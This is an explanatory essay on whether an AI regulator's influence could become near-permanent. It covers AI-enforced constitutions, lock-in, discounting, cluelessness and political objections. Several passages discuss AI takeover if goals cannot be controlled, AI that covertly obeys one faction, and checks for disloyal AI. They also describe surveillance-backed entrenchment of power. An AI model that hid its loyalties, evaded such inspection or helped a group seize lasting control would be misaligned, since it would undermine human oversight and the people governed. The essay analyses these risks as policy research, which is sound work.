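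They may also be right about how people behave. Voters who think an AI body will fail will see all the risk as fixed, and warnings could make them even less willing to fund the body. Evidence that its tests had led developers to fix dangerous models would probably persuade these voters more than a higher estimate of the risk would.

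## A constitution enforced by advanced AI, and the case for near-permanent effects

Carl Shulman's suggestion that advanced AI could enforce a treaty for billions of years is part of a larger argument he made with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. Human institutions depend on people, who die, change their minds and hand over to successors with other priorities. If an institution could run entirely on AI, its lapse rate might be thousands of times lower. A regulator that influenced the founding rules of such an institution could then affect the very distant future, even if the regulator closed within a decade.

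Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The goal might be to uphold a complicated constitution, ban certain weapons or ensure respect for one religion.

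### How AI could preserve a constitution

The founders would begin by recording what they mean by the constitution. The original US Constitution is about 4,500 words long, and judges still argue about how it applies to things its drafters never imagined. An AI system could spend years discussing hard cases with the founders and keep a detailed record of their intentions. If scientists learned to reproduce whole human brains in software, the founders could also leave copies of their own minds.

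They would then have to stop the stored version from changing. Computers occasionally corrupt data, but comparing several copies can correct the errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, the chance is less than one in a billion. Keeping copies on several continents, and eventually on other planets, would also protect the data from fires and earthquakes.

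A harder problem is that AI systems have to learn in order to act competently, and learning might gradually change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever an important question comes up. Several fresh copies could receive the evidence in different orders, to check that the order did not determine the answer. They could also test the systems that do the daily work, reset them to an earlier state and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares consulting fresh copies to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

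Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. AI systems would run its army, police and power stations, so soldiers could not stage a coup and workers could not bring it down by going on strike. It would watch for attempts to build rival armies or weapons of mass destruction, and stop unauthorised groups from settling other planets. Finnveden and colleagues think it could watch every person constantly, because AI systems would probably far outnumber people. Natural disasters would be a minor threat, because volcanoes and asteroids endanger civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines with nuclear power could survive without it.

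The three researchers consider the steps about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain that people could give AI the right goals and keep those goals stable. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up economic growth and new ideas if these threatened its stability. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens. The researchers put the chance that this is feasible at 20% or more.

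### Why MacAskill expects lasting effects this century

MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that are path dependent (history could easily have gone another way), last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and predictably change how good the future is likely to be. An effect that doesn't meet all three conditions gives little reason to fund an institution for the sake of the distant future.

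A lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the set of likely long-run outcomes. Society can still change afterwards. For example, suppose the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after the invention of AGI. Its system of government might change many times, but which country had become dominant could still matter forever.

One objection is that many regimes have planned to last for ever, and all of them have either ended or are still young. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Foreign armies, disloyal soldiers, new technologies and the deaths of leaders ended earlier regimes, and advanced AI could weaken all of these threats. Leaders' deaths may matter less than the others, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite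 an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

A regime could last a million years by extending its hold on power in stages. In MacAskill's example, leaders who expect to stay in power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carried a 10% risk of failure, the regime would have a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. If the yearly risk instead stayed as high as in the first decade, the chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. If the risk per period started at 10% and halved each time, there would be an 81% chance that the regime never ended.

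These figures depend on the assumption that an institution that survives one period is then about as likely to survive a much longer one, and that assumption needs evidence. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies became less likely to end once they had survived their early years, but their data don't suggest that the risk would keep falling for thousands of years.

MacAskill expects some leaders to try to entrench their power. Rapid progress in AI could turn a small technological lead into dominance, and much longer lives would give leaders a selfish reason to protect their position. He thinks the variance in how good the future might be, a measure of how open it is, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement and does not come from a model.

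### What today's institutions could change

A safety institute founded in the 2020s could affect who writes a constitution for the world, though it is very unlikely to write one itself. If its tests could detect that a military AI secretly obeyed one general or company director, they might prevent a small group from seizing power.

An international agency could have a similar influence through treaties. MacAskill describes an agreement that two countries build into all their military and police AI. Each country would have to verify that the other's systems had the agreed goals, which would require much better ways of interpreting AI than exist now. An agency that developed those methods might also settle who could inspect the systems and how countries could amend the agreement.

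America's founders may turn out to have had this kind of influence by accident. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States is the first to build superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the distant future.

A present-day body's influence therefore needs to last only until someone writes the permanent rules. If that happens in 20 years, an influence with a 3% chance of lapsing each year has a 54% chance of surviving until then. If it happens in 100 years, the chance is less than 5%.

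### What a small chance of near-permanence is worth

The hypothetical body prevents £50m of harm a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its influence becomes part of a constitution enforced by AI. The influence would then have a yearly lapse rate of 0.001% and last about 100,000 years on average. Otherwise, the yearly lapse rate is 3%. The table multiplies the benefits in each case by the probability of that case.

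| Discount rate | Costs | From the 99% chance of ordinary persistence | From the 1% chance of near-permanence | Total benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £853m | £595m | £12m | £608m |
| 0.1% | £995m | £1,533m | £490m | £2,024m |
| 0 | £1,000m | £1,600m | £50,000m | £51,600m |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the chance of near-permanence provides only 2% of the benefits, and the body still fails. At 0.1%, it provides about a quarter, but the body would pass without it. With no discounting, the chance of near-permanence provides 97% of the benefits. It provides more than half only at rates below about 0.03%.

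Few people can consistently use a rate that low. Even Stern, who rejected pure time preference, used 0.1% a year to allow for the risk of extinction. The bottom row therefore makes sense only for someone who believes that humanity will soon become extremely safe. The two lower rates make sense only for discounting harm to people's lives and wellbeing, not money.

For the weaker body, which prevents only £20m of harm a year, the small chance of near-permanence can reverse the decision. With no discounting, the benefits from ordinary persistence are £640m, below the £1,000m cost, but the chance of near-permanence adds £20bn. A chance of only 1 in 5,700 would be enough for the body to break even.

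Averaging the lapse rates first would miss almost all of this value, because the average of 2.97% makes the original body worth only £1.6bn with no discounting. As with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the lowest rate matters most over long periods. If the body's influence survived for 200 years, the chance that it was the near-permanent kind would rise from 1% to 82%.

### Tarsney's model of events that cancel long-run effects

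*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, examines how rarely an effect would have to lapse for its value in the distant future to determine how we should spend money today. It compares two uses of $1m. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on extinction risk would, on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion.

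After those thousand years, two kinds of event could cancel the benefit. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilisation might have arisen to replace it if it had already died out. In either case, the original spending no longer makes a difference. The combined yearly rate of such events works like a lapse rate, λ. If people stay on Earth, the spending is worth about

pv/λ

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the wellbeing that humanity enjoys each year. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life, so pv is only 0.00012. To match public health, λ has to be as low as 0.0000012% a year, or one cancelling event every 83 million years.

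Space settlement makes the condition much easier to meet. The number of stars that people can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in λ can multiply the value of survival by 10,000. Work on extinction risk then does more good than public health if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. The table shows how many times as much good it does as public health.

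| Average time between cancelling events | If people settle space | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

The results also depend heavily on how much the money achieves. If it raised the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and Earth supported 100 times as much wellbeing as now, the work would beat public health at any λ below 0.6% a year, even without space travel.

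Ordinary institutions are far less persistent than Tarsney's main estimates require. International organisations lapse at a rate of roughly 1% a year, and at that rate an influence has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving even the first thousand years. Tarsney suggests that reforms of institutions or values have less persistent effects than preventing extinction, because later people can undo them or achieve the same reforms on their own.

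A constitution enforced by advanced AI is supposed to have near-permanent effects, unlike most institutions. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the world might stay in some states other than extinction once it reached them. One could be a world government with lasting power, and people today might affect which kind comes about. In their argument, the most important numbers in the calculation are the probability that such a government forms and the probability that people today can influence it.

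### From possible to probable

Finnveden and colleagues argue that near-permanent institutions are feasible but largely leave open how likely they are. In an illustration based on invented guesses, there is a 50% chance that people build AI able to enforce a constitution and learn to control its goals. If they do, there is a 20% chance that one coalition becomes dominant, then a 20% chance that it chooses permanent rules, and then a 5% chance that a present-day body changed those rules in a way nobody else would have. The combined chance is 0.1%, a tenth of the figure used above. With no discounting, this reduces the invented body's benefits from £51.6bn to £6.6bn. Well-informed people could defend a combined chance a hundred times higher or lower.

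The arrangement could also fail after it began. Copying protects a constitution from random errors but not from a mistake in the original, which every copy would preserve. Identical systems may also share a weakness, so one cyber attack could succeed against all of them. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a world with centralised power might be more vulnerable to such an attack. They also point out that if people never learn to control the goals of AI, AI systems with other goals would probably take over. That outcome might also last, but it would not be a success for AI governance.

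The argument has an even larger gap in how it deals with rivals. Its strongest version assumes that one institution has uncontested power from the start. Without that power, a country that froze its technology to protect its constitution could fall behind one that did not. MacAskill replies that several countries could reach a permanent balance if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems. But he concedes that past defensive advantages were temporary, since castles and trenches protected people only until attackers invented ways to overcome them.

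### Would the effect be good?

Even a certain and permanent effect is no reason to fund an institution if nobody can tell whether the effect will be good. The philosopher James Lenman raised a general version of this problem in 2000. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and whose mercy leads, many generations later, to the birth of Hitler. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explain, many actions, both important and trivial, affect which people are born. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that a moral theory based on consequences could not guide people's choices.

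A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that unknown consequences do not undermine ordinary judgements about expected value. Burch-Brown similarly argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that we can have good evidence that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, even though we cannot trace the effects of a single act.

Greaves accepted this kind of reply only for some choices. Helping a stranger across the road may change who is later born, but so may not helping, and there is no reason to expect either set of changes to be worse. In other cases there are specific arguments on each side and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction and argues that the problem is more serious than she believed.

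AI regulation clearly raises the harder kind of problem. Strict licensing might stop a reckless company from releasing a dangerous system, but it might also leave the most powerful AI with a few companies and governments, which would then be in the best position to write permanent rules. MacAskill expects governments to want widespread surveillance during rapid AI progress, partly to prevent catastrophes such as bioweapon attacks, but the same surveillance would help them stay in power.

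Suppose that the invented body again has a 1% chance of near-permanent influence, but experts put the chance that this influence is good anywhere from 40% to 60%. Bad influence would do as much harm as good influence would do good. With no discounting, the body is worth between minus £8.4bn and £11.6bn before costs. At a discount rate of 3%, the range is only £593m to £598m. An official who uses the 3% rate can therefore ignore the uncertainty about whether the influence would be good, but one who does not discount may be unable to say whether the body should exist.

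Greaves and MacAskill answer that people who are uncertain about the long run can pay for research or save their money until they know more. That is reasonable for a charity but less useful to a government that must decide this year whether to license a new model, since refusing to decide also has long-run effects.

### The value of keeping rules open to change

Some rules that people wanted to make permanent now look appalling. In March 1861, the US Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery within a state. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If the 1861 amendment had been ratified, an AI system that faithfully enforced it would have blocked the Thirteenth.

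Waiting to make a rule permanent can therefore be very valuable. Suppose a permanent rule does £100m of good a year if it is right and £100m of harm a year if it is wrong. Its drafters are 60% confident in it now and would be 90% confident in their choice of rule after 50 years of debate. Adopting a rule now brings an expected £20m a year from next year, while waiting brings nothing for 50 years and then an expected £80m a year.

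| Discount rate | Adopt the rule now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £667m | £608m |
| 1% | £2,000m | £4,864m |
| 0.1% | £20,000m | £76,100m |

Waiting is better at any discount rate below about 2.8%. The people who care most about the distant future have the most to gain from lasting institutions, but they also have the strongest reason not to make their present opinions permanent.

However, someone else might impose a bad permanent rule during the 50 years. With a discount rate near zero, waiting remains better unless the chance of this is more than one in three. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people have accepted in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

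This is more attractive than a fixed list of values, but it is hard to design. An AI system that rejected every conclusion its original version would have found shocking could not have learned that slavery was wrong. Voting can also become meaningless. MacAskill points out that people may one day choose the preferences of the new minds they create, and a government could then manufacture a permanent majority. An institution today could still do useful work on both problems, for example by developing tests of whether a military AI would obey a newly elected government.

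### Tiny probabilities

The case for long-run effects can hold under very pessimistic assumptions, but only by relying on very unlikely events. Tarsney assumes a one in a million chance that humanity both settles space and faces at most one cancelling event every million years. That chance alone makes work on extinction risk worth at least 47 times as much as work on public health. Adding a one in a million chance that settlers use the energy of whole stars to run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds raises the ratio to more than 100 billion.

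Tarsney is uneasy about this result because most of the expected value could depend on assumptions whose joint probability is 10^−18 or less. One reviewer of his paper thought the chance of the most ambitious kind of space settlement might be as low as 10^−1000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle a disagreement that large.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that people sensibly wear seat belts to reduce risks of about one in a million. They add that a whole society has a much better chance of affecting the long run than a single donor, and that rules for ignoring small probabilities have strange consequences of their own. The seat belt comparison shows that a small risk can deserve attention. But people know the risks of driving from billions of journeys, and no one has observed a constitution enforced by AI. For an AI institution, weak evidence is a more serious problem than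 low probability, since 1% or even 0.1% is not tiny by the standards of public policy.

Tarsney proposes measuring how much a decision depends on extreme possibilities by removing the best and worst outcomes and seeing when the preferred option changes. The original hypothetical body passes at a 0.1% discount rate even if officials ignore the chance of near-permanence. Without discounting, the weaker one passes only because of that chance. Officials could publish both results so that ministers know when they are paying mainly for a remote possibility.

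### Political objections

Critics also object to the influence that long-term arguments give to the people who make them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk relied too heavily on the values of a small, unrepresentative group. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that utopian hopes about the distant future were driving the race to build AGI and distracting people from the harm AI companies already do. The objection is especially strong against a permanent constitution, because the people it affects most cannot vote on it, and any group claiming to speak for them can make its own preferences look enormously important.

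Greaves and MacAskill limit their moral argument to choices that do not seriously violate anyone's rights or demand very large personal sacrifices. This excludes some of the worst things a government might do in the name of future generations, but leaves open who should write the rules. The two sides have less to disagree about on many present policies. For example, limits on AI surveillance and independent scrutiny of AI companies would protect people now and make it harder for a small group to entrench itself later.

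Thomas Jefferson proposed a stricter limit in a letter to Madison in 1789. He thought that the earth belonged to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that regular expiry would invite disorder. An ordinary AI regulator would lose surprisingly little value under Jefferson's limit. If the invented body's rules had a 90% chance of renewal every 19 years and faced no other risk, they would lapse at a rate equivalent to about 0.55% a year. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be about £1,040m, still more than the £853m cost. But the rules would last only 190 years on average, so the expiry clause would remove almost all of the extra value from the chance that they last 100,000 years.
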